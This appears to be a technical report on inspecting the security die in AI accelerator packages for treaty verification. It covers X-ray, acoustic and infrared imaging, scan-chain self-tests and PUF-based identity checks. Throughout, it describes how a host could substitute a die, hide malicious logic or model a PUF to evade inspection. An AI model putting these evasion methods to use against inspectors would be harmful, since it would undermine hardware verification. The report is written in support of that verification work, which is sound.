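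A square millimetre of circuitry 5 micrometres deep contains about 7.8 × 10¹³ elements, each a 4-nanometre cube. Imaging them at 14,000 per second would take about 177 years. A security die of 20 square millimetres would take about 3,500 years.

Coarser resolution reduces the number of elements by the cube of their width:

| Resolution (nm) | Elements in 1 mm² × 5 µm | Time at 14,000 per second | Time at 100 times that rate |
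|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 177 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 5.0 × 10¹² | 11 years | 41 days |
| 19 | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 years | 6 days |
| 50 | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 100 | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 4 days | 1 hour |

The times for coarse scans are probably too optimistic. In the 2019 experiment, a scan at 19 nanometres covered a region 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours and produced 8.7 billion voxels, or about 40,000 per second. An overview scan at 500 nanometres covered a 300-micrometre square in 30 hours, at about 210 voxels per second. This is probably because the microscope had to move the beam across the whole area at either resolution. At the overview scan's speed, a square millimetre would take two weeks, and the images would not clearly show any wires in a modern logic chip's lower layers.

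Inspectors don't need 4-nanometre resolution if the security die uses an old process. By Yahyaei and colleagues' rule, a resolution of 50 nanometres would be just enough for wires 100 nanometres wide. At the reported rate, imaging a 20-square-millimetre die would then take almost two years. The lower resolution requirement is a reason, besides lower cost, for an agreement to specify an old process.

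### Brighter sources

A larger supply of coherent X-rays would shorten these times. Holler and colleagues estimate that better accelerators, mirrors and optics could together increase it 10,000-fold, enough to scan a square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in less than 30 hours. At that rate, the security die would take up to 25 days. Levi and Aeppli predict that a square centimetre could be scanned in under 30 hours, but at 250-nanometre resolution, which is too coarse to check the wiring of a 65-nanometre circuit.

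The Swiss Light Source, where the group works, has completed part of this improvement. In *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, the Paul Scherrer Institute promises up to 100 times the coherent X-ray flux at the group's beamline (the experimental station on one of the synchrotron's beams). The beamline received its first X-rays after the upgrade in July 2025. According to a later status page from the institute, staff had to postpone installing a mirror, commissioning was continuing, and the coherent flux had not yet been determined. The last column of the table is therefore still a projection.

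In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose using the flat, layered structure of chips to reduce the amount of data needed. This could help an inspector, provided that the method doesn't assume the wiring follows the published layout, which the scan is supposed to test.

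*The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes an instrument at the Advanced Photon Source, near Chicago, that its developers planned to open to users in mid-2026. It can map areas of 10 by 10 millimetres in two dimensions and image samples up to 3 millimetres across in three dimensions. At the same synchrotron, an AI agent used live ptychographic images to find the boundary between two regions of a chip, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026). Such an agent could help inspectors find the right part of a die faster, but it would not shorten each fine scan.

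### What "non-destructive" means here

The researchers call ptychography non-destructive because the X-rays leave the circuit in place, so every layer can be imaged again, unlike with electron microscopy. But in the 2017 and 2024 experiments, they had to cut a small piece out of the chip. Laminography leaves the die in one piece, but someone must first remove it from its package and grind away most of its silicon.

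Thinning is essential at 6.2 keV, the X-ray energy the group used. X-rays at that energy have a penetration depth of 30 micrometres in silicon, so fewer than one photon in ten billion would pass straight through an unthinned die, which is roughly 0.7 millimetres thick. Higher-energy X-rays penetrate further, but researchers still thin their samples. For *BeST* (2026), they exposed the die of a microcontroller from the 40-nanometre generation and thinned it from the back before imaging it with 12.4 keV X-rays at a synchrotron in Hamburg.

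The scan may also stop the die from working. Holler and colleagues warn that high X-ray doses can slightly deform a chip during the scan, although their software can correct the image. A dose that deforms a chip is probably far above the tens of thousands of rads that can damage a microprocessor, so inspectors should assume that any die they scan this way will not return to service.

### Sealed packages and sampled dies

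Ptychography can't examine the security die inside a sealed accelerator. The PtychoProbe instrument goes up to 30 keV, and at that energy a copper lid 2 millimetres thick lets through about three photons in a billion. Removing the lid would still leave the interposer, solder and substrate in the beam's path, and inspectors would have to separate the die's wiring from everything underneath it in the image. A brighter source would shorten the exposure but wouldn't make the wiring easier to separate.

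The method is more promising as an alternative to electron microscopy for dies that inspectors have removed from a sample of packages. Its main advantage in a treaty is that it preserves the evidence, so if the host disputes a mismatch, both sides can scan the same spot again, even at different synchrotrons. Woo lists new or upgraded machines in the United States, France and China, so rival states could each use one they trust.

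Until scans become much faster, inspectors could examine only small parts of each die. Scanning one randomly chosen 40-micrometre square of a 20-square-millimetre die would take about 60 hours at the 2019 speed. The scan would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of touching an addition the size of the 1,341 malicious gates, about 45 micrometres across. Rather than search at random, inspectors would do better to use ptychography on places they already have reason to check, such as the circuits that store the signing key or a spot where an electron microscope has found a mismatch on another die from the same batch.

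## Acoustic microscopy of the layers inside the package

Ultrasound clearly shows whether two layers touch or have separated by a fraction of a micrometre, because even a very thin air gap reflects nearly all of the sound. The two cases look much the same in an X-ray image. Chip companies therefore use scanning acoustic microscopy to find bad bonds. An inspector could use it to check how the factory attached the security die and to look for signs that somebody has since replaced it.

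### Echoes and time gates

The microscope's transducer converts an electrical pulse into a burst of ultrasound, and a lens focuses the burst on the package. The package sits in water because air would block sound at these frequencies. At every boundary between two materials, part of the burst bounces back to the transducer, which records the strength of the echoes over time.

The depth of a boundary is vt/2, where v is the speed of sound in the material and t is the time the echo takes to return. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so the echo from the far face of a die 0.7 millimetres thick arrives about 170 nanoseconds after the echo from the near face.

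To image a single layer, the operator sets a time gate, which keeps only the echoes that arrive within a chosen interval. The transducer moves back and forth across the package, and the strongest echo within the gate at each point sets the brightness of one pixel. A later gate gives an image of a deeper layer. In *Acoustic Micro Imaging Analysis Methods for 3D Packages*, Semmens describes a method that stores all the echoes at every point, so inspectors could examine other depths after returning the package. Xi and colleagues say acoustic microscopy takes minutes for a centimetre-scale chip, much less time than a fine X-ray scan.

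A second transducer on the far side can instead record the sound that passes through the package. A gap at any depth casts a shadow, so one scan covers every layer. However, *Verification of Delamination Observed in SAM Transmission Mode (Thru-Scan) Using Reflection Mode* (2018) reports that such a scan can't show which layers have separated and has rather poor resolution.

### Why a thin gap stands out

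The strength of an echo depends on the acoustic impedance Z of the two materials, which is density multiplied by the speed of sound. For a wave passing from material 1 into material 2, the reflected fraction of the amplitude is

R = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

In millions of kilograms per square metre per second, Z is about 19.6 for silicon and 0.0004 for air. It is about 5 for a typical underfill, the epoxy that fills the space around the microbumps. This gives:

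- silicon to underfill: R = (5 − 19.6)/(5 + 19.6) = −0.59
- silicon to air: R = (0.0004 − 19.6)/(0.0004 + 19.6) = −0.99996

The minus sign means the echo comes back inverted. Well-bonded underfill reflects about 59% of the amplitude. Where the underfill has separated from the die, the air gap reflects practically all of it, so that area looks brighter.

The formula assumes thick layers, and sound can pass through a layer much thinner than its wavelength. But the impedance of air is so low that even a 100-nanometre gap transmits less than a ten-millionth of the energy at 100 megahertz (MHz). Detection therefore depends much more on the gap's width than on its thickness. *Non-Destructive Evaluation*, from CALCE, an electronics reliability centre at the University of Maryland, says acoustic microscopy can detect separations less than a micrometre thick, which are difficult to detect with X-ray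 radiography. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging*, a 2025 review by Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, cites an experiment that detected 100-nanometre gaps in hybrid bonds, although at much higher frequencies.

Measurements on solder show that the formula is only a rough guide. Solder's impedance is close to silicon's, so a solder bond should reflect little, and Semmens reports that solder die attachments do. Yet Meshki Zadeh and colleagues cite a study in which solder bumps produced an echo three times as strong as the underfill's. The thin layers of metal and insulation between the silicon and a bump may explain the difference. Inspectors would therefore need reference scans of real packages that they had later opened and checked.

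### Frequency against depth

The wavelength is the speed of sound divided by the frequency, so a higher frequency can show smaller defects. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a defect is very likely to be detectable if it is wider than half a wavelength. In silicon, half a wavelength is about 42 micrometres at 100 MHz and 4 micrometres at 1 gigahertz (GHz). But materials absorb higher frequencies more strongly, so those frequencies don't reach as deep. The table gives examples from Semmens and, for 1 GHz, from *New Scanning Acoustic Microscopy Technologies Applied to 3D Integration Applications* by Czurratis, Djuric and colleagues.

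| Frequency | Wavelength in silicon (µm) | What the sound reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 84 | The lowest bond in a plastic-encased stack of four dies, each 80 µm thick |
| 230 MHz | 37 | Bonds below the first level in a bare stack of six dies |
| 300 MHz | 28 | Microbumps 20 µm across, under one die |
| 1 GHz | 8.4 | Microbumps under 5 µm of polymer |

Images near the surface can be sharper than these wavelengths suggest, because sound has a shorter wavelength in the water where the lens focuses it. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues cite a comparison where a 300 MHz transducer resolved details of 10 to 15 micrometres and a 1.12 GHz transducer resolved about 1 micrometre. The 1.12 GHz transducer had a focal length of only 80 micrometres, and the researchers had to etch away part of the package to reach the chip. Gigahertz microscopy is therefore useful for packages that inspectors have already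 opened. To image through a lid, they would have to use much lower frequencies, which show defects tens of micrometres wide.

### Scans of stacked dies and an interposer

One of Semmens's examples shows how easily a scan can miss a defect. Sound sent through the plastic-encased stack of four dies in the table revealed voids, but a reflection scan at 75 MHz missed several of them. A scan at 100 MHz showed them in the lowest bond, between the fourth die and the substrate. They became much clearer when software rebuilt the image from only the 51 MHz component of the echoes.

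Starting with a 50 MHz transducer would not have worked. The water and plastic absorb the higher frequencies in each pulse most, so too little of the 50 MHz signal would have reached the voids. An inspector should therefore try several frequencies and, if possible, practise on a similar package with known defects. An agreement that fixed a single frequency in advance would make it easier for the host to hide a bad bond.

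In the bare stack of six dies, a 230 MHz scan showed a large separation at one corner of the first bond and another large void deeper down. The upper voids also cast shadows on the deeper image, where an inspector could mistake them for further defects. The edges of the stack looked unbonded too, because the manufacturer had intentionally turned every second die by 90 degrees. Inspectors would need the assembly drawings to interpret such an image.

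Semmens's silicon interposer sample is closer to an AI accelerator. At 300 MHz, failed microbumps under the top die appeared white or were missing from the image. The larger bumps below the interposer needed a 230 MHz transducer with a longer focal length. An inspector could use similar images to see the security die's outline and check whether its bumps are bonded.

Echo times also give the thickness of the die. Czurratis and colleagues describe electronics that sample the echoes every 140 picoseconds, equivalent to about 0.6 micrometres of silicon. The thickness measurement would reveal a substitute die that the host had ground to a noticeably different thickness.

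Acoustic microscopy gives no information about a die's circuit, because the wavelength in silicon at 100 MHz is about 800 times the width of the finest wires in a 65-nanometre process. A piece of blank silicon with added bumps, which could pass a CT scan, would also pass an acoustic scan if it had the right thickness.

### Signs of rework or separate bonding

To replace the security die after the inspector's first visit, the host would have to remove the lid, clear away the underfill, melt the solder, attach another die and add new underfill. Leftover epoxy could trap voids under the new die. The die might also sit at a slight angle, so its echoes would return at different times. If the new underfill had a different composition, its echoes would differ in strength from those of the old material around it.

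The work could also damage neighbouring parts. NASA's *CSAM Final Report* reports that some kinds of stress make layers in plastic packages lose adhesion, and the heat needed to melt solder could have that effect. Prying could crack a die. *Practical Interpretation of Die Crack Origin in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) reports that an ordinary scan of one layer can detect such a crack but gives limited information about where it started or how deep it goes. The paper combines several kinds of acoustic scan to find the origin, which could help an inspector distinguish prying from ordinary wear.

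Sound can also help distinguish solder from glue. Semmens notes that epoxy, unlike solder, gives a significant echo even where the bond is good. If the host had glued a dummy die to the interposer, the inspector should see a continuous layer of epoxy with no pattern of bumps.

These studies looked for manufacturing defects, so it is uncertain how reliably inspectors would recognise a replaced die. Separate bonding is also normal in a package made of chiplets, since the factory may attach the compute die, memory and security die at different stages. It is suspicious only if it differs from the process the host declared. If the host installed a substitute during the original assembly, there would be no rework to find.

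Better manufacturing could also make replacement harder to detect. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent paper on a hybrid bonding process designed to allow rework. If factories can routinely remove and replace a die without leaving damage, the host could do the same.

### Lids, air gaps and water

The lid is probably the greatest obstacle on an accelerator. Sound must pass through the copper and the thermal interface material, which carries heat from the dies to the lid, and then return the same way. By the reflection formula, a copper lid over a polymer thermal material would reduce the energy of the echo from the die's circuit side to roughly a hundredth of what a bare die would return, even before absorption. A soft-metal thermal material would let more sound through, because its impedance is closer to that of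 copper and silicon.

*Quantitative TIM Coverage Analysis Using CSAM and 3D XRM for Advanced Packages* (2026) reports that sound can't cross the air-filled cavity that some lids leave inside the package. A host could hide the security die by leaving the thermal material off it, and could plausibly argue that such a small die needs no cooling. A deliberately poor bond above the die would also hide everything below the bond, and the inspector would see a bright patch that looked like a manufacturing defect. An agreement could require a good bond between the lid and the security die, and apply the same rule as for X-rays to any package that inspectors can't scan properly.

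Microbumps also scatter the sound, because its wavelength in underfill at 100 MHz is about 30 micrometres, similar to the width of a microbump. The scattering blurs the image of the interposer and the C4 bumps below. Woychik and colleagues call acoustic microscopy the principal tool for finding voids in hybrid bonds, but report noisy images with limited resolution and weak contrast when the connections are very close together.

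In a stack of thin dies, the echoes overlap. Echoes from the two faces of an 80-micrometre die arrive 19 nanoseconds apart, while a two-cycle pulse at 100 MHz lasts 20 nanoseconds. Sound can also bounce within the upper layers and return at the same time as an echo from deeper down. Overlapping echoes are mainly a problem in the memory stacks, but they could also help a host hide a thin extra die above or below the security die. X-ray CT would be a useful second check.

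The host may object to putting an expensive accelerator in water, and Xi and colleagues warn that immersion might damage the sample. The inspector would have to remove the cooler and possibly take the package off its circuit board. If the lid had a vent hole, somebody would also need to seal it to keep water out of the cavity.

### Rework and ordinary variation

Genuine packages also differ from one another. Woychik and colleagues explain that tiny particles, rough surfaces and uneven pressure can all leave voids in hybrid bonds, especially near the edges. Repeated heating and cooling in normal use can crack underfill. If a sample is bowed, parts of the bond will also be out of focus. *Scanning Acoustic Microscopy Technologies Applied to 3D Semiconductor Integration Applications* describes a microscope that corrects for bow in whole wafers by adjusting the lens height during the scan.

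If 1% of honest packages had voids that looked like rework, scanning 1,000 honest packages would flag about ten. The actual rate is unknown. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues complain that much of the literature doesn't systematically measure how often acoustic scans detect defects, and that operators judge the images inconsistently. They describe a neural network that classified defects in flip-chip packages (whose dies lie face down on their bumps) with 99.71% accuracy. If that accuracy applied to each bump, the network would misclassify about 23 of the security die's roughly 8,000 microbumps.

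Inspectors could scan many packages to learn what normal variation looks like, then open some of those that stand out. Comparing each package with its own earlier scan would probably be more reliable, although ordinary use could also cause new cracks and gaps. Wear shouldn't make a void in hardened underfill disappear, so a void that was in the first scan but missing from the second would be much stronger evidence of a replaced die than a new void would.

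## Infrared imaging through the back of the die

A blank piece of silicon with the right bumps could pass both an X-ray scan and an acoustic scan. It would fail an infrared inspection, because infrared light passes through the back of a die and shows the circuit on the other side. The equipment is cheap and doesn't damage the die. However, the back of the die has to be bare, and an accelerator's lid normally covers it.

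### How infrared light gets through silicon

Silicon absorbs photons with enough energy to free an electron from its place in the crystal. This takes about 1.12 electronvolts, the energy of a photon with a wavelength of roughly 1,100 nanometres. Photons of visible light have more energy than that, so silicon looks opaque. Light with a wavelength longer than 1,100 nanometres mostly passes through, and absorption is already fairly weak at 1,000 nanometres.

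*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023), describes a method that uses this property to image a chip already on a circuit board. Infrared light shone on the back of the chip crosses the silicon, reflects off the metal layers closest to the transistors and returns to a camera. A grid of power wiring often hides these layers when the chip is viewed from the front.

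The camera can be an ordinary digital camera with its infrared-blocking filter removed. Its sensor is also silicon, so it loses sensitivity at the same wavelengths where the die becomes transparent. At 1,000 nanometres, Huang estimates that a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and that 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about 10% of the light. The light crosses the die twice, so about 1% remains. In an unthinned die 0.7 millimetres thick, the same rate of absorption would leave about 0.002% after both crossings.

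Slightly longer wavelengths pass through silicon much better. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, in the version on Huang's blog, Bunnie Studios, recommends LEDs with a wavelength of about 1,050 to 1,070 nanometres. Above 1,100 nanometres, the image becomes too faint and noisy.

The angle of the light also affects the image, because many features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength and scatter light in particular directions, much as a hologram does. Bunnie Studios' *Designing The Light Source for IRIS* describes a machine that moves its 1,050-nanometre lights around the chip to control the angle. To compare images from two visits, an inspector would need to use the same angles both times.

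### Image size and resolution

One image covers only a small part of a die. With a 10× lens, it is 0.8 millimetres wide, according to the blog series that includes Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026). The machine takes overlapping images, but its position can be wrong by tens of micrometres, and ordinary panorama software handles the repeated patterns on a chip poorly. Huang's program picks a distinctive patch in the overlap and searches for it in the neighbouring image. It then shifts the image one pixel at a time to minimise the squared difference between the overlapping areas. A person checks the images along the top and left edges, because an error there would spread across the whole picture.

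bunnie's *IRIS*, the slides for a talk in December 2024, gives a cost of under €300 for a manual setup and about €5,000 for the automated machine. Each image takes less than ten seconds. A security die of 20 square millimetres would need about 200 images, so an inspector could photograph it in roughly half an hour and stitch the result in another 10 to 15 minutes.

The smallest spacing that a microscope can resolve is about

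d = λ/(2NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For 1,050-nanometre light and an NA of 0.5, d is 1.05 micrometres. The finest wires in a 65-nanometre process are about a tenth of that width.

A silicon lens pressed against the die could resolve finer detail than a lens separated from it by air, because the numerical aperture (NA) can't exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the circuit, which is 1 for air and about 3.5 for silicon. Even at an NA of 3.5, the smallest resolvable spacing, d, would be 0.15 micrometres, which is too coarse to confirm a modern circuit wire by wire.

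### Pairing the image with a self-test

Huang proposes combining the image with an electrical test. In the image, an inspector can see and count the chip's large blocks, such as memories, data converters and input/output circuits. The inspector can also use the image to put bounds on how much memory a block contains and how many logic gates fit in a region. The test checks what the gates do, which the image can't show.

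Most chips already contain a suitable test circuit, called a scan chain. It links the chip's registers, which hold data between steps of a calculation, into a long line. A tester shifts a pattern of bits into the registers, lets the logic gates act on it and shifts out the result. With enough patterns, the tester can work out what the gates between the registers do.

By itself, this test is circular, because it relies on the circuit's own output to check the circuit. Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* explains that a malicious chip could detect the test, answer using an unmodified copy of the logic, and behave differently afterwards. But it would need extra gates to detect the test, track its progress and calculate the correct answers. If even the smallest circuit that can do all this is large enough to detect in the image, an attacker cannot hide it from the inspector.

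The designer can make cheating harder by making the test more complicated. Huang suggests a test that condenses data from both normal operation and the test into a checksum. To fake the checksum, the attacker has to reproduce all the data that went into it, so the cheating circuit grows as the designer includes more. Running the test at high speed also helps, because the cheating circuit's gates must then sit close to the logic they imitate, where they are easier to notice.

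The difficulty of the test has to match the blur in the image. Bunnie Studios gives these estimates:

| Manufacturing process | What the image can show | Self-test needed |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Individual gates, probably well enough to count them | A simple scan chain may be enough |
| 22 nm | The number of gates, to within a couple of dozen extra one-bit registers | Several chains with patterns that can't be predicted from each other |
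| Most advanced | A much looser limit on the number of gates | More chains and other design measures, so that cheating takes hundreds of gates |

The estimate for 22 nanometres is less favourable than Huang's 2023 estimate that a 28-nanometre design would need only a few bits of data in the checksum. Those bits would add a few registers and some gates, which could fit within the later margin of a couple of dozen registers. An old process therefore makes infrared inspection much stronger, as it does ptychography. Moving the security die from 65 to 130 nanometres could make it about four times larger, but even 80 square millimetres would be only about 3% of the interposer's area in the baseline package.

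Infrared imaging should detect the 1,341 malicious gates that an X-ray scan of the whole package would miss. That number is far above the detection margin for a 22-nanometre chip, and bunnie's slides list even additions of ten to a hundred gates as "probably detectable". But detecting them depends on distinguishing real gates from filler cells, which occupy the gaps between gates. Much of a chip can be filler, so a host could replace some of it with logic without making the die larger.

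### Changes that add no gates

Some attacks don't need extra space on the die. Huang cites work by Becker and colleagues (2013) on changing only the doping (the trace elements) of existing transistors. The altered transistors look the same as the originals in an infrared image. Huang expects that careful circuit design could force an attacker to add enough logic to be visible, but the designer would have to build in this protection because imaging alone can't provide it.

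The slides give another example, a cipher that repeats the same calculation for 14 rounds. An attacker could change a few connections in the middle metal layers so that only two of the rounds affect the output. The chip would still take the normal time and could decrypt its own messages, and the infrared image would be unchanged. The self-test helps most against this kind of change. The attacker has added no logic for faking the answers, so the chip would give the wrong result when the inspector loaded a known key and message.

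A scan chain can also expose secrets, including the signing key, so manufacturers often disable it after the factory test. Bunnie Studios suggests letting the user run the test once and then disabling the chain permanently, but an inspector who returns a year later couldn't repeat the test. For a treaty, the die could instead erase its key before every scan and generate a new one afterwards. The inspector would then have to record the new public key at each visit.

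Designers leave spare gates on a chip so that they can fix bugs by changing only the wiring, and an attacker could use these gates in the same way. In a reply to a reader, Huang recommends connecting the spare gates to the scan chain, so that the test results change if somebody uses them.

According to the slides, a host that controls the foundry could also keep the same number and arrangement of gates but replace some with other types, although this might change the chip's speed or power consumption. In 2024, Huang was still training a neural network to count gates automatically and had no rigorous way to calculate how much malicious logic a given self-test would allow. Pairing imaging with a self-test is therefore a good argument for a particular kind of design, but inspectors would have to work out how much malicious logic the test would allow in the actual security die.

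### A chip made for infrared inspection

The first serious test of the idea may be the Baochip-1x, a security chip that Huang helped design for TSMC's 22-nanometre process. Orders for an evaluation board opened in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *Our Campaign Has Launched!*). The chip's package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, and Crowd Supply, which sells the board, says the back is polished to make inspection easier.

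Polishing the back of the die makes the images noticeably clearer. Huang's images of another 22-nanometre chip were less clear because grinding had left small ridges on its back, which bent the light.

The Baochip images show how infrared imaging can limit what a chip hides. An extra memory block is easy to see, even with a basic home setup. In the May 2026 post, Bunnie Studios found that the number of memory blocks matched the published source code. Other checks could miss a few kilobytes of secret memory, because it would not change the size of the chip, its power consumption would be lost in normal variation, and software couldn't find it if it responded only after a secret sequence of commands.

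The images also show how many columns each memory has, because the circuits that read the columns are wide enough to see. Individual rows are too small to see. An attacker with unusual access to the foundry might be able to add a row, and Huang is unsure whether an infrared image would reveal it at 22 nanometres. Imaging therefore reduces the memory an attacker could hide from kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes. That is still enough for a copy of a cryptographic key, though the attacker would also have to hide the logic that used it.

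Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* says that the parts of the chip that compute on data are open, but the USB interface, the internal data bus and the analogue circuits are not. A treaty would need a more open chip than this. Open design kits, which contain the foundry's rules and standard cells, exist for 130 and 180 nanometre processes. This is another reason to choose an older process if inspectors want to compare every visible cell with a public layout.

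### Keeping the view open in an accelerator

IRIS works on ordinary flip-chip packages with exposed silicon. Bunnie Studios shows an infrared image of AD102, the 5-nanometre die in Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, taken by the photographer Fritzchens Fritz. A data-centre accelerator is much harder to image because its copper lid, heat spreader and most thermal materials are opaque to infrared light. The metal wiring in a memory stack or another die on top would also block the view.

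Newer processes add another obstacle by putting power wiring on the back of the die. Huang confirms that IRIS can't see through this metal and suggests moving the keys and cryptography to a separate device made with an older process. A security die is already such a device. Even if the inspector can't examine the compute die this way, the factory can still make the security die without metal on its back.

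An agreement could require the security die to sit near the edge of the interposer, with its back facing up and nothing above it. The back should be thin, polished and free of paint or markings, because laser-marked part numbers interfere with autofocus and can hide what is underneath. The lid would need an opening wider than the die, since the light comes in at an angle. For a die 4.5 millimetres wide under a lid 2 millimetres thick, light at 45 degrees from either side would need an opening at least 8.5 millimetres wide. A small, low-power die could probably do without cooling from the lid. The opening would also give ultrasound a direct path to the die.

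Image quality also depends on how heavily the wafer is doped. The slides report that TSMC's lightly doped silicon gives clear images, while the heavily doped silicon used by Intel, and possibly by the Chinese foundry SMIC, scatters too much light. Bunnie Studios reports promising early results with a 1,064-nanometre laser, whose narrow range of wavelengths avoids the light that scatters most. But US export controls make such lasers harder to buy, so rival states might prefer to specify lightly doped wafers.

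Even a perfect image would show only the security die, which could still be a decoy while another chip answers the self-test. Inspectors would have to combine the image with cryptographic identity checks and measurements of the wiring.

### AMD's protection die

Leaving the back of the die visible also helps attackers. Huang got the idea for IRIS partly from a 2018 paper in which researchers aimed a laser microscope at the back of a chip to extract its secret keys. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, an AMD security bulletin from September 2026, covers an optical attack on the company's reconfigurable chips. It advises customers at high risk to consider coatings that make the back of the die harder to reach.

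In November 2026, AMD announced Versal chips with this protection built in. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reprints the company's press release, a protection die bonded to the compute die covers its entire back and contains sensors that detect physical attacks. If somebody tampers with the protection die or removes it, the chip won't start. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the target markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology.

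This design would defeat both parts of Huang's method. The protection die's circuits and wiring would block the camera, and the chip wouldn't start if the die were removed, so the inspector couldn't run the self-test. But the link between the two dies is close to what a treaty needs, since it makes a compute die depend on a separate security component.

Huang avoids the conflict by assuming that the owner wants to check the chip and has no reason to attack it. AMD's customers want protection from whoever gets hold of the device. Under a treaty, the host has the device and may want to extract the signing key to forge records, so the security die needs protection from the host while remaining visible to the inspector.

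Makers of commercial security chips are under pressure to favour protection over inspection. Bunnie Studios explains that certification schemes such as Common Criteria can give an open design a lower score, because public source code makes flaws easier to find. Some protection is still compatible with inspection, as in the Baochip-1x, which has a protective mesh and sensors that detect electrical attacks but leaves its back exposed.

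A removable cover over the opening in the lid could be a reasonable compromise. The security die would erase its key whenever somebody opened the cover, and the inspector would photograph the die, run the self-test, close the cover and enrol a new key. The host could still open the cover between visits, but that would erase the enrolled key and the inspector would notice. This only works if the die reliably detects when the cover is opened, even when the accelerator has no power, so the sensor would need a battery and would have to be part of the audited design.

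## Asking the die to prove its identity electrically

Two dies printed from the same masks look alike in any image. To tell them apart, the inspector can send the security die a challenge to which only one die should be able to produce the correct response. The test takes seconds, works through any lid and leaves the package unharmed, so the inspector can repeat it at every visit. But the response is a string of bits, so the inspector can't see where it came from.

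### Enrolment, challenge and answer

The usual method is a digital signature. The die holds a private key, and the inspector holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The protocol has five steps:

1. Before assembly, a tester presses probes against the loose die's contacts and powers it up. The die creates a key pair and outputs the public key.
2. The inspector records the public key with the results of every other test on that die.
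3. The factory seals the die in a package.
4. The inspector generates a long random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the package.
5. The die signs the challenge, and the inspector checks the signature with the recorded public key.

The challenge has to be new each time, or the host could record a genuine answer and replay it. Enrolment has to come before assembly, because an inspector who enrols a finished package can recognise that package later, but its key might belong to a die that nobody examined.

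Nobody has to guard the die between enrolment and the final test, provided that its private key exists nowhere else. If the host swaps the die on the way to the packaging plant, the substitute can't produce a valid signature.

### Stored keys and keys from a weak PUF

The simplest design stores the private key in fuses or flash memory. If the factory writes the key, it can keep a copy. Generating the key on the die with a random number generator avoids this, but the key still remains in memory when the power is off. Bellemare warns that an attacker can read fuses with a microscope.

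A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. The most common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. Each SRAM cell contains two small amplifiers that drive each other in a loop, so the cell settles at either 0 or 1. Tiny differences between the transistors determine which value it takes when the power comes on. Most cells take the same value every time, and the pattern across many cells differs from one die to the next.

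Engineers call this a weak PUF because it accepts very few challenges. An SRAM PUF accepts only one, which is to switch it on.

A few cells change at each start, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. The die therefore uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) so different from each other that a damaged one is still recognisable. At enrolment, the die reads its start-up pattern R, picks a random codeword C and stores

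W = R ⊕ C

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. At a later start, the die reads a slightly different pattern R′ and calculates R′ ⊕ W. The result is C with errors only where R′ differs from R. The code removes the errors, and the die derives its key from C. The stored value W, called helper data, should not reveal the key by itself, so the secret is absent when the die is off.

Weak PUFs are already in wide commercial use. Synopsys' *Chiplet Security* reports that hundreds of millions of devices contain the company's version, and describes three levels of identification for chiplets: a raw SRAM fingerprint, a secret key derived from it, and a key pair with a certificate from the manufacturer. Under a treaty, the manufacturer may be the party under inspection, so both sides would have to keep a register of public keys in place of the certificate.

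### Strong PUFs and machine learning

A strong PUF accepts an enormous number of challenges. The basic design, the arbiter PUF, sends a signal down two paths through a chain of N stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the paths cross at one stage. At the end, a circuit called the arbiter outputs +1 or −1 depending on which path delivers the signal first. With 64 stages there are about 18 billion billion challenges, too many for anyone to record all the answers.

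At enrolment, the inspector would record the die's answers to randomly chosen challenges, then keep the list secret and use each entry once. The die would not need a key or any cryptography.

However, the host doesn't need the full list. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the answer as

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

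where wᵢ is the difference in delay between the two paths at stage i. If cᵢ is −1 where the paths cross and +1 where they don't, xᵢ is the product of cᵢ and all the later challenge bits. Anyone who knows the challenge can calculate every x. The only unknowns are the delays, so a 64-stage PUF has just 64 numbers to learn, and each observed answer narrows them down.

*Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) tested this on a reconfigurable chip. Collecting 20,000 challenges and answers took about 15 hours, and training a model on them took at most a minute. The model predicted at least 99% of new answers.

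Combining several arbiter PUFs into one output makes the attack harder. With nine combined, the same attack used 75,000 pairs and predicted each PUF with about 96% accuracy. If the errors are independent, it would predict the combined output correctly only about 75% of the time. If the inspector accepted up to 25% wrong answers to allow for noise, the model would still pass roughly half the time.

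More complicated designs have not lasted long. Fei and colleagues list one proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. Such designs often pass standard tests of randomness, but passing is weak evidence that a model can't predict them. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy. That number is useful to an inspector only if something limits the host's access, because the host has the die all year. Even a limit of one challenge per second would allow 86,400 a day.

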